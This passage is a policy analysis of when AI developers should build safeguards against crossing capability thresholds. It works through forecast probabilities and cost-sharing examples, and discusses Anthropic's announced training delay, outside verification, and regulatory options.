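| 1.5 | 4% | Not crossed | Monitoring |
| 1.7 | 15% | Not crossed | Monitoring |
| 1.9 | 37% | Not crossed | Monitoring and delay |

The probability used to decide when to start building safeguards also has to cover the time needed to build them. Suppose they take six months to build, and the threshold is forecast to be crossed eight months from now, with an SD of five months. The chance that it has already been crossed is 5%. A developer that waits for this chance to reach 10% will start in about seven weeks and finish just before the central date of the forecast, so there is a 47% chance that the crossing comes first. The chance of a crossing within the next six months, before safeguards started now would be ready, is already 34%.

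Anthropic's own measures do not depend on a published probability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is sufficient.

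The same objection applies to acting on a probability, perhaps more strongly. Different readings of Anthropic's acceleration put the probability anywhere from 1% to 50%, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the one that lets it continue. This would be harder if the policy fixed the data, baseline and method in advance, and an outside evaluator with full access did the calculation. METR's study shows that such access is possible, but also that a company can withhold most of the evidence from everyone else.

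The cost of a safeguard and the losses it prevents also fall on different people. Suppose a safeguard costs €20 million and would prevent €1 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear 5%. The safeguard is worth adopting for society if the probability of that harm is above 2%, but a developer that counts only its own losses would wait until it reached 40%. Regulators could correct this by setting the probability at which developers must act, or by making developers liable for more of the harm. There is no credible figure for the loss from a catastrophe that nobody could repair or compensate for, so the probability at which to act becomes a political choice.

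A yes-or-no threshold is easier to explain and enforce than a probability, which is the best argument for keeping one. That advantage is small when it takes judgment to decide whether the threshold has been crossed, as it does for the pace of progress. A policy could combine a yes-or-no rule with a probability by requiring the developer to act when an evaluator puts the chance of crossing the threshold before safeguards are ready above, say, 10%. The developer would also have to publish that probability.
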